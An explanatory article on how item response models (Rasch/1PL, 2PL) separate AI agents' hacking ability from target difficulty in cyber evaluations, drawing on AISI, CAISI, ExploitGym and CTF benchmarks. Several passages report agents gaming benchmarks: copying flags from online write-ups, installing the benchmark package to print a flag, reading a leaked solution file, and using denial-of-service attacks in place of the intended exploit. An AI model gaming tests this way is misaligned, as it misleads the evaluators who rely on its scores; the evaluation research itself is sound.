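# Separating an AI agent's hacking ability from the weakness of its target in cyber evaluations

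## What a hacking score measures

A cyber evaluation tests how well an AI system can break into computers. The evaluators set up a program, machine or network that they control, give the system a goal such as reading a protected file, and record whether it succeeds. The main result is usually a success rate. A high rate may come from a capable attacker, a weak target, or both, and the rate alone does not show how much each contributed. Educational testing has the same problem, since a pupil's mark depends on both the pupil and the exam. Statisticians in education developed latent-trait models, which estimate the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty from the same set of answers, and evaluators of AI hacking have started to use them.

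Results from cyber evaluations now inform decisions about which models to release and who may use them with safeguards off. OpenAI and Anthropic assess their models with suites from an outside evaluator, according to Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most advanced models. Models also beat new tests soon after people build them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had expected its hardest test to stay unbeaten "for a lot longer" than it did, Shanklin (2026) noted in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

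### The parts of a test

An evaluation needs an agent, a target, a success condition and a budget. The agent is the attacker, which consists of a language model and the scaffold, tools, token budget and settings that the evaluators run it with. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its instructions, runs the commands it writes and returns the output. The target is the system, program or network that the agent has to attack, as it was during the test, which may differ from what its designers intended. The success condition is the check, usually automatic, that decides whether a run succeeded. The budget limits the run in hours, dollars or tokens, which are the short chunks of text used to measure how much a model reads and writes.

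The "agent" being scored includes more than the model. In *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced working exploits for 120 real software flaws with the developer's safety filters switched off. An exploit is an attack that uses a flaw to gain something, such as the ability to run the attacker's own code. With the default filters and instructions, the same model produced no working exploits.

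Most of the tests come in one of three forms. The most common is the capture-the-flag task, or CTF, a security puzzle that is solved by recovering a hidden string, the flag. Researchers have collected problems from past human CTF competitions into benchmarks for AI. NYU CTF Bench, for example, holds problems from 2017 to 2023. In one of them, a reverse-engineering task called "1nsayne", the solver receives a compiled program and has to work out the flag by studying how the program behaves. Grading is a simple check of whether the submitted string matches the flag.

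In exploit-development benchmarks, the agent starts from a known flaw and must produce a working attack. ExploitGym contains 898 flaws from real software: ordinary programs, the JavaScript engine inside Chromium-based browsers, and the core of the Linux operating system. For each flaw, the agent gets the source code and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to turn that input into an attack that runs code with privileges it should not have. A flag sits where only such code can read it. In one case that Wang and colleagues describe, GPT-5.4 began with a five-line script that produced only a harmless error message in the release version of the browser engine. The agent found a variant that leaked memory, built on it step by step, and eventually ran its own command on the target.

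A cyber range is a simulated network of hosts and services in which an attack takes many linked steps. The attacker typically gains a foothold (a first machine or account under its control) and works inwards from there. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network, and the agent's aim is to steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the full attack has 32 steps in 9 milestones, and the agent has a budget of up to 100 million tokens and uses Kali Linux, a standard kit of hacking tools. Ranges allow partial credit. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours.

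### Two quantities in one number

AISI sorts its CTF tasks into four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert", and in April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time. Suppose a second agent also scores 73%, but on apprentice-level tasks. Most readers would rank Mythos Preview well ahead, and they would probably be right. Because the two scores are equal, that ranking depends entirely on the difficulty labels and is only as reliable as they are.

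Researchers can see how much the target contributes to a score by keeping the agent the same and changing only what it faces. Wang and colleagues first ran their benchmark with the usual defences of modern software turned off, then reran the tasks each agent had solved with the defences on. Mythos Preview fell from 157 successes to 45, and GPT-5.5 from 120 to 21. Information about the target also affects the score. When Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, gave GPT-5.5 a set of web applications to attack, it solved 16.1% of the tasks, and 33.0% of the same tasks with more concrete hints.

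Some of this help is so routine that evaluators forget to count it. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *PACEbench* that CTF benchmarks work on a "presumption of guilt", meaning that the agent knows the target machine has a vulnerability. A real intruder has no such assurance and may spend days on a machine that has no vulnerability.

Evaluators can learn more from the results of each task than from an average. The natural way to record these results is a response matrix, which has one row per agent, one column per task, and a success or failure (or a count of successes) in each cell. The invented example below groups the tasks into two sets to save space, and includes a third agent that has attempted both.

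| Agent | First set of tasks | Second set of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | not run |
| B | not run | 73% |
| C | 95% | 20% |

Agent C does better than A on the first set and worse than B on the second. B therefore ranks above A, even though A and B never attempted the same task and nobody has labelled either set as easy or hard. The ranking is valid only if a single scale of skill fits both sets, so that an agent strong at one kind of task tends to be strong at the other. B and C must also have faced the same second set, in the same state. If a technician left a security hole open on the day B ran, B's 73% and C's 20% were measured on different targets, and the comparison is invalid even though the table shows no sign of a problem.

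### Why a target can be easier than its label

A label like "expert" or "20 hours" records how hard somebody expected a target to be. The target may turn out to be easier for four reasons.

The simplest explanation for a high pass rate on tasks labelled hard is that the label was too high from the start. Task authors often set difficulty by professional judgement, and they can misjudge what an AI agent will find hard. Irregular reports that recent models have mostly saturated its older single-task evaluations, "even those rated as hard". The models may have become very good, or the ratings may have been too high, and the pass rate alone is not enough to tell which. For 17 of their tasks, Liu and Huang's group gave a firmer measure of difficulty, the share of human practitioners who had solved each one, which ranged from 30% to 86%.

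A second possibility is misconfiguration, where the deployed target unintentionally differs from its design. The outstanding case of 2026 is AISI's range Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. A router fault had given them a better starting position than AISI intended, a detail that Zorz (2026) picked out of the technical report in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Such faults can also make a target harder or impossible to solve. When Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) prepared the 210 problems of NYU CTF Bench for their experiments in *CTFusion*, they found 26 that needed repair. Nine lacked files needed to start the target and five came with incomplete materials, so an agent's failure on these tasks shows nothing about its ability.

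An agent may also find the answer without attacking the target. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that agents had read the solution to one CTF task in a configuration file, where somebody had left it by accident. A loose success condition can similarly let agents pass without showing the skill being tested. CAISI saw models crash servers with generic denial-of-service attacks, which only knock a machine offline, when the task was meant to test whether they could exploit a particular weakness.

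Finally, the solution may already be public. Competition players publish write-ups, so the answers to old CTF problems can often be found online and may also be in a model's training data. Lee and colleagues gave an existing hacking agent a web search tool, and its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. In the logs, they found 71 cases of what they class as cheating. In 63 of these, the agent copied the flag directly from an outside source. For the challenge "1nsayne", it installed the benchmark's software package from the internet and printed the flag without doing any reverse engineering.

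Memorised answers are harder to catch than looked-up ones because they leave no web request. Lee and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for memorisation. First, agents solved 14.4% of the old benchmark problems but only 6.3% of the problems in live competitions, whose solutions did not exist yet. This suggests memorisation, but the live problems may also have been harder. Second, the researchers kept the problems the same and told agents to rely only on their own reasoning, not on prior knowledge of the task. Successes dropped from 49 to 35 out of 360. This is a better comparison, though agents that followed the instruction might also have held back knowledge they could fairly have used.

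CAISI classes both the leaked configuration file and the public write-up as "solution contamination", which is sensible for spotting cheating, but the two problems need different fixes. Evaluators can delete a stray file and rerun the test the same day, but a published solution remains available, so the task is no longer useful for testing any agent with web access.

### Unintended paths

A pass is any run that the grader accepts. Evaluators can't throw out every pass that did not follow the designers' plan, because finding a weakness that nobody planned for is a large part of hacking, and an agent that does so has shown the ability under test.

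ExploitGym shows how common this is. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags there, 90 of them through a flaw other than the one it was given. Mythos Preview captured 226, 69 of them through a different flaw. Wang and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the agent had usually come across a more powerful flaw near the assigned one and switched to it. More rarely, it concluded that the assigned flaw was unusable and audited the source code for a new one. They call this an important capability signal, but their main score counts only attacks on the assigned flaw, partly because agents may already know of other flaws in old software and partly because a fixed flaw gives every agent the same problem. In the AGENTCYBERRANGE tests, agents even found a previously unknown vulnerability in ComfyUI, a popular program.

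A legitimate solve is a pass that the agent reached by attacking the target within the rules, whether or not anyone foresaw the route. Breaking in through a forgotten service therefore counts, but copying a flag from a website does not. CAISI's transcript reviewers can similarly mark a run as an "unintended solution", separately from the categories for cheating. Illegitimate passes are common enough to matter, since Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, found a demonstrated exploit behind only 62% to 87% of recovered flags, depending on the benchmark.

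An agent that exploits an unplanned vulnerability has really broken in, but the break-in may have been far easier than the task's difficulty label suggests, because the label describes the planned route. To judge how strong the agent is, evaluators need to know how difficult the target was in the state the agent found it. If nobody knew about the vulnerability until the agent used it, nobody will have measured that difficulty beforehand.

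## Estimating ability and difficulty together

Evaluators can also estimate a target's difficulty afterwards, from the results of the agents that attacked it. Latent-trait models do this by treating every agent's ability and every task's difficulty as unknown and solving for all of them at once from the whole response matrix. They have to be estimated together because a failed attempt is stronger evidence that a task is hard when the agent is strong, and an agent's strength is judged by the difficulty of the tasks it solves.

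### The 1PL model

The simplest of these models describes each agent by one number, its ability θ (theta), and each task by one number, its difficulty δ (delta). The chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

P(success) = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability exceeds the difficulty by 1, it succeeds 73% of the time, and an advantage of 3 raises this to 95%. If its ability falls short by 1, it succeeds 27% of the time, and a shortfall of 3 lowers this to 5%.

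The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 73% chance is odds of about 2.7 to 1. Rearranging the formula shows that θ − δ is the natural logarithm of the odds, called the logit, so ability and difficulty are both measured in logits. Each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, on every task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses the same formula with smaller units, so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds.

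The formula is called the "one-parameter logistic" or 1PL model because each task has a single parameter. It is also called the Rasch model, after Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician who worked on educational tests. According to the obituary *Georg Rasch 1901 1980*, he introduced the model and a new method of fitting it in a 1960 book and in his Berkeley symposium paper, *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology* (Rasch, 1961). Truong and Koyejo (2025) point out in *AI Measurement Science* that the formula is older. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same form in 1952 for contests between two competitors, and chess ratings use it too. An attempt on a task can be treated as a game between the agent and the task. Rasch added the requirement that, for measurement, a comparison between two people should come out the same whichever questions they answer. Frederic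 Lord, a psychometrician at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, helped develop the broader theory over the same period.

### Two agents and three tasks

Take a stronger agent with θ = 2 and a weaker one with θ = 0, and give both of them three tasks. The formula predicts these success rates:

| | Easy task (δ = −1) | Middle task (δ = 1) | Hard task (δ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger agent (θ = 2) | 95% | 73% | 27% |
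| Weaker agent (θ = 0) | 73% | 27% | 5% |

The stronger agent leads by 22 percentage points on the easy task, 46 on the middle one and 22 on the hard one. In log-odds, it leads by 2 on all three tasks, with 3, 1 and −1 against the weaker agent's 1, −1 and −3. The lead is constant because the difficulty δ cancels when we subtract one agent's log-odds from the other's: (θ₁ − δ) − (θ₂ − δ) = θ₁ − θ₂. On any task that both agents attempt, the stronger agent's odds of success are therefore e², or about 7.4, times the weaker agent's odds.

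Rasch wanted this property. Evaluators can work out which of two agents is stronger, and by how much, without knowing how hard the task was, but they have to give both agents the same task in the same state.

If the agents face different tasks, task difficulty no longer cancels out. The stronger agent scores 73% on the middle task and the weaker agent scores 73% on the easy one. Reporting only these two rates would make the agents look equal, although their odds of success on any shared task differ by a factor of 7.4. The two 73% scores on expert-level and apprentice-level tasks in the previous section raised the same problem, and the model can be used to calculate how large the error could be.

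### How fitting works

Real evaluations start from the other end. The evaluators have a matrix of successes and failures, and want the values of θ and δ that lie behind it. The usual method is to find the values that make the observed matrix most probable. For any proposed set of values, the probability of the whole matrix is its likelihood:

L = ∏ p^y × (1 − p)^(1 − y), where p = σ(θ − δ)

The symbol ∏ multiplies together the expressions for all the cells. In each cell, y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and θ and δ are the values for that cell's agent and task. The expression therefore equals p if the agent succeeded and 1 − p if it failed.

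Suppose an agent solves the easy and middle tasks and fails the hard one, with one run at each. If its ability is 2, the probability of these results is 0.95 × 0.73 × 0.73, or about 0.51. If its ability is 0, the probability is 0.73 × 0.27 × 0.95, or about 0.19, so an ability of 2 fits the results better. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, once ability and difficulty are known, success on one task does not change the chance of success on another.

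A computer can search for the best values by repeatedly correcting its estimates. Suppose both agents make 100 runs at each task and succeed at exactly the rates in the table. The search starts with every θ and δ at 0, which predicts a 50% success rate for both agents on every task. The stronger agent succeeds in 195 of its 300 runs, more than the predicted 150, so its ability estimate goes up. The weaker agent succeeds in only 105, so its estimate goes down. Each task has 200 runs and a prediction of 100 successes. The easy task has 168, so its difficulty estimate goes down, and the hard task has 32, so its estimate goes up. The middle task has exactly 100, so its estimate does not change.

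The computer then recalculates all the predictions and corrects again. Truong and Koyejo show that the size of each correction depends on the observed successes minus the predicted successes, summed over a row or column. The search stops when these sums reach zero, so the predicted total matches the observed total for every agent and every task. Here the abilities settle at 1 and −1 and the difficulties at −2, 0 and 2. Every difference between these values is right, although the values themselves are not the ones that produced the data.

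A 1PL fit uses only the total number of solves for each agent and each task. If two agents attempted the same tasks equally often and have equal totals, they get the same ability estimate, even if one solved the easy tasks and the other solved the hard ones. Solving hard tasks while failing easy ones is unusual and may point to a fault in a task, but the ability estimate does not show this pattern.

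Estimating ability and difficulty together is less reliable when there are only a few tasks, because errors in the abilities distort the difficulties. Adding agents does not remove this distortion, since each new agent adds another unknown ability. Truong and Koyejo consider the distortion small in benchmarks with more than 100 tasks, but many cyber suites have fewer.

Rasch's fitting method removes the agents' abilities from the calculation. It pairs each run at the easy task with a run by the same agent at the middle task, and keeps only the pairs with exactly one success. In these pairs, the odds that the success was on the easy task are 7.4 to 1 for both the stronger and the weaker agent, because the agent's ability cancels out. Counting the pairs therefore shows that the tasks are 2 logits apart, without any estimate of how good the agents are.

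Another remedy is to assume that the abilities follow a bell curve and to average over that curve while estimating the tasks' difficulty. Unlike Rasch's method, this also works for more complicated statistical models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies it to results from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks.

### The zero point and the links between tests

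The fit returned abilities of 1 and −1 instead of 2 and 0 because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the differences between them, so the predicted success rates stay the same. Analysts therefore have to choose a zero point. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) sets the average ability of its agents to 0. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) instead sets the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0.

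The choice of zero point affects whether existing ability estimates shift when a new agent is added. If zero is the average agent, two agents might have abilities of 1 and −1. When a third agent is added that is 2 logits better than the stronger one, the average rises by 1 logit and the first two estimates drop to 0 and −2, although neither agent has become worse. If a fixed task were the zero point, their estimates would stay the same apart from estimation error.

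A more serious limit appears when different agents attempt different tasks. Suppose the stronger agent attempts only the middle task and the weaker agent only the easy one. Each scores 73%, so each agent is 1 logit above its own task. The same results would be just as likely if the two agents were equal and the two tasks were equal, or if the second agent were the stronger one and its task the harder one. Running each agent on its own task any number of additional times would not show which explanation is correct.

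A third agent that attempts both tasks can connect them, as agent C did in the previous section. If its ability is 1, it solves the easy task 88% of the time and the middle task 50% of the time. Its log-odds are 2 and 0, so the middle task is 2 logits harder. Since the first two agents were equally far above their own tasks, they must also be 2 logits apart. A task that both of those agents attempted would have served the same purpose. In educational testing, such a shared question or group of pupils is called an anchor. Its position stays fixed so that results from different tests can be put on one scale.

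Schools mostly rely on small sets of anchors because few pupils can take every test. A language model can take as many tests as its evaluators will pay for, which is why *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) recommends linking tests through shared models. Old models can also connect tests from different years. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), the May 2024 version of GPT-4o has scores on 17 measures spanning 2024 to 2026. Giving a model many tests is less practical on cyber ranges, because a single attempt can use 100 million tokens.

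Ability and difficulty can be estimated together even when most agent-task pairs have no score. Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks with 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible number, after dropping any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. Theory suggests that even sparser data can work. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025) examines score matrices whose cells are filled at random, and gives the density below which the agents and tasks probably split into unconnected groups, which is just under 5% for roughly 100 agents and 100 tasks. But evaluators seldom choose cells at random. They tend to run new agents on new tasks and drop the old ones, so a matrix can be much more than 5% full and still split into unconnected groups.

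A link between tests also needs mixed results. If the third agent had solved the easy task every time and the middle task never, it would still connect the two tests, but its results would show only that the middle task is harder, with no upper limit on the difference. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE in the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2021) makes the general point that a connected set of comparisons between competitors does not guarantee a finite estimate.

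The anchor must also be the same in both tests. In part of the data that Ho and colleagues used, outside testers had run different models with different scaffolds. If a linking agent gets a better scaffold or a larger budget for the second test, that test's tasks look easier than they are, and agents that attempted only those tasks get ability estimates that are too low. An anchor task whose target has changed between tests distorts the estimates in a similar way.

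Ability and difficulty are hardest to separate when an evaluation team has tested only one agent on one new task. If the team builds a new range and the agent solves it in 73% of runs, the team learns only that the agent's ability minus the range's difficulty (θ − δ) is about 1. That result fits a strong agent on a hard range as well as a weak agent on an easy one. To separate the two, the team needs the agent's ability from other tasks or the range's difficulty from other agents. If it estimated the agent's ability at 2 from earlier tests, the range's difficulty is about 1.

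### Perfect and zero scores

An agent that succeeds in every run has no finite ability estimate. Suppose it solves one task 10 times out of 10. The probability of that record is 28% if θ − δ is 2, 62% if it is 3, and 94% if it is 5. The probability approaches 100% but never reaches it, so a higher ability estimate always fits better. For an agent that never succeeds, a lower estimate always fits better. A task that every agent solves, or that every agent fails, likewise has no finite difficulty estimate.

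Such results still contain information, and evaluators can report it as a one-sided bound. They look for the lowest success rate that would produce an unbroken run of successes at least 5% of the time, and convert it to logits. If the runs are independent, the bounds are:

| Record | Success rate is at least (95% confidence) | θ − δ is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3 out of 3 | 37% | −0.5 |
| 5 out of 5 | 55% | 0.2 |
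| 10 out of 10 | 74% | 1.1 |
| 20 out of 20 | 86% | 1.8 |
| 100 out of 100 | 97% | 3.5 |

An agent whose ability is slightly below a task's difficulty could still succeed three times out of three. Even 10 successes out of 10 show only that the agent's ability is probably at least 1 logit above the difficulty. The unbroken successes on Zero Energy also give only a lower bound, and it applies to the range with its router fault, not to the range as AISI designed it. An agent with no successes gets an upper bound instead, so 0 out of 10 means that θ − δ is probably −1.1 or lower.

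Many analysts want a number instead of a bound, and they get one by adding a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before any results arrive. This is usually a bell curve centred on 0. The prior penalizes extreme values, which keeps the estimate finite, but the estimate then depends heavily on the prior. If an agent solves each of the three example tasks in its only attempt, and the difficulties are assumed to be known, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 puts the agent's ability at about 1.3, while a standard deviation of 2 puts it at about 2.8. Truong and Koyejo describe a standard deviation of 1 as the standard choice. It is reasonable for keeping a large fit stable, but it is a poor basis for a headline claim about an agent that has solved every task it was given.

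Clipping has the same drawback, though less obviously. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* replaces scores above 99.5% with 99.5% before converting them to logits, so a perfect score becomes a logit of 5.3. With a cut-off of 99.9%, it would have been 6.9.

Analysts also sometimes discard tasks that every agent passed or every agent failed, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did. Those tasks cannot help rank the agents already tested, but in a cyber suite, a task that no agent has solved is worth keeping to test the next one. It also shows roughly where the current agents' abilities end, though its exact difficulty remains uncertain. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them and scores near zero barely change as difficulty rises.

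### Missing cells, repeated runs and partial credit

Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) note in *A Measurement Science Roadmap* that most of the response matrix is missing in both human and AI testing, because no student takes every test and no model attempts every benchmark. These gaps are easy to handle because the likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the observed responses only.

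A plain average is a poor way to compare agents that attempt different tasks. If the stronger agent attempts only the middle and hard tasks and the weaker agent attempts only the easy and middle ones, both average 50%, but a linked 1PL fit would still place them 2 logits apart. Recording untried tasks as failures would be worse than ignoring them, because tasks an agent was never given would lower its estimated ability.

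Cells can safely be left out only if, given the known results, the reason they are missing is unrelated to how the runs would have ended. If evaluators discard runs that hit a time limit, most of which would have failed, the remaining runs overstate the agent's ability. When a report gives a success rate for completed runs, readers need to know how many runs did not finish, and why.

Repeated runs can enter the model as separate observations, as Krsteski and Meyer treat them in their data on 497 agents and 5,230 tasks. More runs reduce the uncertainty at a predictable rate. At a true success rate of 73%, the standard error of the estimate of θ − δ is about 0.7 logits with 10 runs and about 0.2 with 100. Runs are most informative when success and failure are equally likely. The stronger agent nearly always solves the easy task, so a run on it provides less than a quarter as much information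 as a run on the middle task.

Running an agent many times on one task does not show how well it does on others. The agent may happen to know the software in that task unusually well, and 100 runs would only measure that advantage very precisely. Truong and Koyejo note that some language models are nearly deterministic at certain settings. An agent using such a model may repeat the same success or failure every time, in which case a 73% chance of success is better understood as the share of similar tasks it can solve.

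Evaluators should also record the result of each attempt separately. If they count a task as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, the stronger agent's success rate on the hard task rises from 27% to 79%. Mixing that rate with single-attempt results would make the agent look much better, or the task much easier, than it is.

Partial credit, which matters most for cyber ranges, needs more care. The psychometrician David Andrich extended the Rasch model to graded results, with a separate difficulty for each increase in the score. A simpler approach is to treat each step of a range as its own task, include only the steps that the agent reached, and leave the others blank. An agent cannot attempt later steps until it has finished the earlier ones, so counting unreached steps as failures would penalize it many times for one obstacle.

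Scoring a range as a single pass or fail can make two agents look further apart than they do on each stage, while averaging the stages can make them look closer. If a range has three consecutive stages as difficult as the three example tasks, the stronger agent completes it in 0.95 × 0.73 × 0.27, or 19%, of runs, and the weaker agent in just under 1%. Their odds of finishing differ by a factor of about 24, although their odds of passing each stage differ by a factor of only 7.4. If evaluators instead average the three tasks as a benchmark, the agents score 65% and 35%, and their odds of success differ by a factor of only 3.5.

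### Adding discrimination: the 2PL model

The 1PL model has no way to represent this, because it assumes that every task separates agents equally sharply. The two-parameter logistic or 2PL model, which *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* takes from Lord's work of 1980, gives each task a second number, its discrimination a:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − δ))

Difficulty still marks the ability at which an agent succeeds half the time. Discrimination sets how steeply the success rate climbs around that point. With a = 1, the formula reduces to the 1PL model, and the two agents succeed on the middle task 73% and 27% of the time. With a = 2, they would succeed 88% and 12% of the time, and with a = 0.5, 62% and 38%. Between these two agents' abilities, the three-stage range above behaves like a task with a discrimination of about 1.6, and the three-task average like one with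 about 0.6. Ho and colleagues fit a curve of this form to whole benchmarks, using fractional scores in place of single successes. In their model, a shallow slope means that the benchmark mixes tasks of widely different difficulty.

The discrimination parameter lets a fit give more weight to tasks that distinguish well between agents. An agent's estimated ability no longer depends only on how many tasks it solves, since a success on a task with high discrimination counts for more. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that two models with the same accuracy can therefore receive different abilities. The gap in log-odds between two agents on a shared task becomes a(θ₁ − θ₂). Difficulty still cancels, but the gap now depends on the task's discrimination, a, so no single odds ratio, such as 7.4, holds on every task.

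In a 2PL model, the scale's unit is arbitrary as well as its zero. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination leaves all the predictions unchanged, so Ho and colleagues also had to fix WinoGrande's discrimination at 1. An ability gap of 2 from a 2PL fit means 7.4 times the odds of success only on tasks with a discrimination of 1.

Statisticians have long disagreed about which model to prefer. Rasch's followers regard unequal discrimination as a defect in the test and would remove the tasks that do not fit. Others would choose a model that fits the data. Results from safety benchmarks support the second view. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each of eight benchmarks, and statistical tests ruled out equal discrimination on all of them.

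They also found that estimates of the extra number, discrimination (a), can be unstable. When they split their language models into two halves and fitted each half separately, the 25 most discriminating items on one benchmark, AdvBench, kept only 28% of their discrimination in the second fit. Adding priors raised this to 68%. The cause is similar to the problem with perfect scores. If every agent above some level solves a task and every agent below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate of a grows without limit. With only ten or twenty agents, such a split can easily happen by chance.

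The 1PL model is therefore a good starting point for a cyber evaluation with few agents, and there is some evidence that it does well on agent tasks. Krsteski and Meyer fitted it to 17 benchmarks, including cybersecurity. When they compared a random successful run with a random failed one, the successful run had the higher fitted θ − δ about 94% of the time. When every task was given the same difficulty, differences between agents alone still produced 72%. Estimating one difficulty per task accounted for the rest.

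## How these models are used in cyber testing

In December 2025, CAISI still reported cyber results as plain percentages. Its evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking listed scores for seven models on CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on real web applications, and on Cybench, a set of CTF tasks. GPT-5 and Opus 4 were about level on CVE-Bench, at 65.6% and 66.7%, but GPT-5 led 73.5% to 46.9% on Cybench. Readers had to work out how much stronger GPT-5 was overall. By May 2026, CAISI was using a 1PL model, fitted to the results of individual tasks, to estimate such differences.

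### CAISI's capability scale

CAISI (2026) used the 1PL model in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese language model. The data covered 35 language models and 16 benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI chose the 1PL model because it was simple and predicted results well.

CTF-Archive, which CAISI built from difficult challenges on an Arizona State University platform, has 285 tasks, while one of the mathematics tests has 30. If every result counted equally, CTF-Archive would have nearly ten times the influence of that test. CAISI instead gave the five domains equal weight and split each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks. When a model is better at some domains than others, these weights determine how much strength in mathematics can make up for weakness in hacking.

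CAISI labels the scores "IRT-Estimated Elo", after the chess ratings, and follows the chess convention that 400 points multiply the odds of success by 10. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.30, so 400 points are 2.30 logits and one logit is about 174 points. A gap of D points multiplies the odds by 10^(D/400):

| Gap in points | Gap in logits | Odds multiplied by | Stronger agent's success rate where the weaker one succeeds 10% of the time |
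|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.58 | 1.8 | 16% |
| 174 | 1.00 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 3.2 | 26% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 10 | 53% |
| 460 | 2.65 | 14 | 61% |

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's. Each score has a 95% interval of ±28 points. If the two errors are independent, the 95% interval is about 420 to 500 points for the gap and about 11 to 18 for the ratio of the odds.

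That ratio applies to single tasks, and benchmark averages make the gap look smaller. On CTF-Archive the two models scored 71% and 32%, so their odds of success differ by a factor of only about 5. Averaging over easy and hard tasks had the same effect on the three-task benchmark in the previous section.

But averaging cannot explain every mismatch. Opus 4.6 scored 999, which is 199 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, yet DeepSeek did better on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, a test of scientific reasoning. Its leads were only one to five percentage points, but under a 1PL model the agent with higher ability should do better on every benchmark, whatever mix of easy and hard tasks it contains. DeepSeek seems to be relatively good at mathematics and science and relatively bad at the rest, and a single ability score cannot represent that.

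The choice of benchmarks affects the result for the same reason. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its technical report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's suite it looked about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. Rasch wanted a comparison to come out the same whichever questions the evaluators used, and this one did not. CAISI committed to its suite before seeing any results, so it did not pick tests because they made DeepSeek look weak, but the suite could still happen to emphasize what DeepSeek is bad at.

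### A separate scale for hacking

Mathematics scores are of little use for judging how well a model can hack, so in its July assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI fitted a second 1PL model to cyber results alone. The results came from four benchmarks: ExploitBench, CTF-Archive, and two that CAISI calls "historical", Cybench and CVE-Bench. Including the historical benchmarks lets CAISI place older models that never attempted the newer tests on the scale, provided that some models attempted both kinds.

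ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome. The agent receives a vulnerable build of the engine and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. There are 16 flags for each flaw, for achievements that range from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code, and the score is the share of all the flags that the agent captures. These are the results for the two newer benchmarks:

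| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | no score | 32% (imputed) |

On the combined scale, GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. But hacking involves several skills, and a model can be better at some than others. Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at building exploits but somewhat behind it on CTF tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were almost level on ExploitBench but 22 percentage points apart on CTF-Archive. A model's position on the cyber scale therefore depends partly on which of the four benchmarks it was tested on.

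The research group Epoch AI built a similar index, the "Cyber-ECI", by combining scores on about fifteen whole benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model constructs exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on this index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that, on the same index, GLM-5.3 scored highest among models whose weights anyone can download, matching the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Because most of the index's benchmarks measure exploit construction, a model with GPT-5.5's profile would probably do worse on it than on a scale that gives CTF tasks more weight.

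### Filling in a missing score

CAISI marks DeepSeek V4 Pro's 32% on CTF-Archive as "imputed from a subset of samples via IRT", meaning that DeepSeek attempted only some of the 285 challenges and CAISI used the fitted IRT model to predict the remaining results. CAISI does not describe the steps. In the standard method, the analyst estimates the agent's ability from the tasks it attempted, takes the difficulty of the other tasks from other agents' results, and uses the 1PL formula to predict the agent's chance of success on each one. The imputed score is the average of the real results and the predictions.

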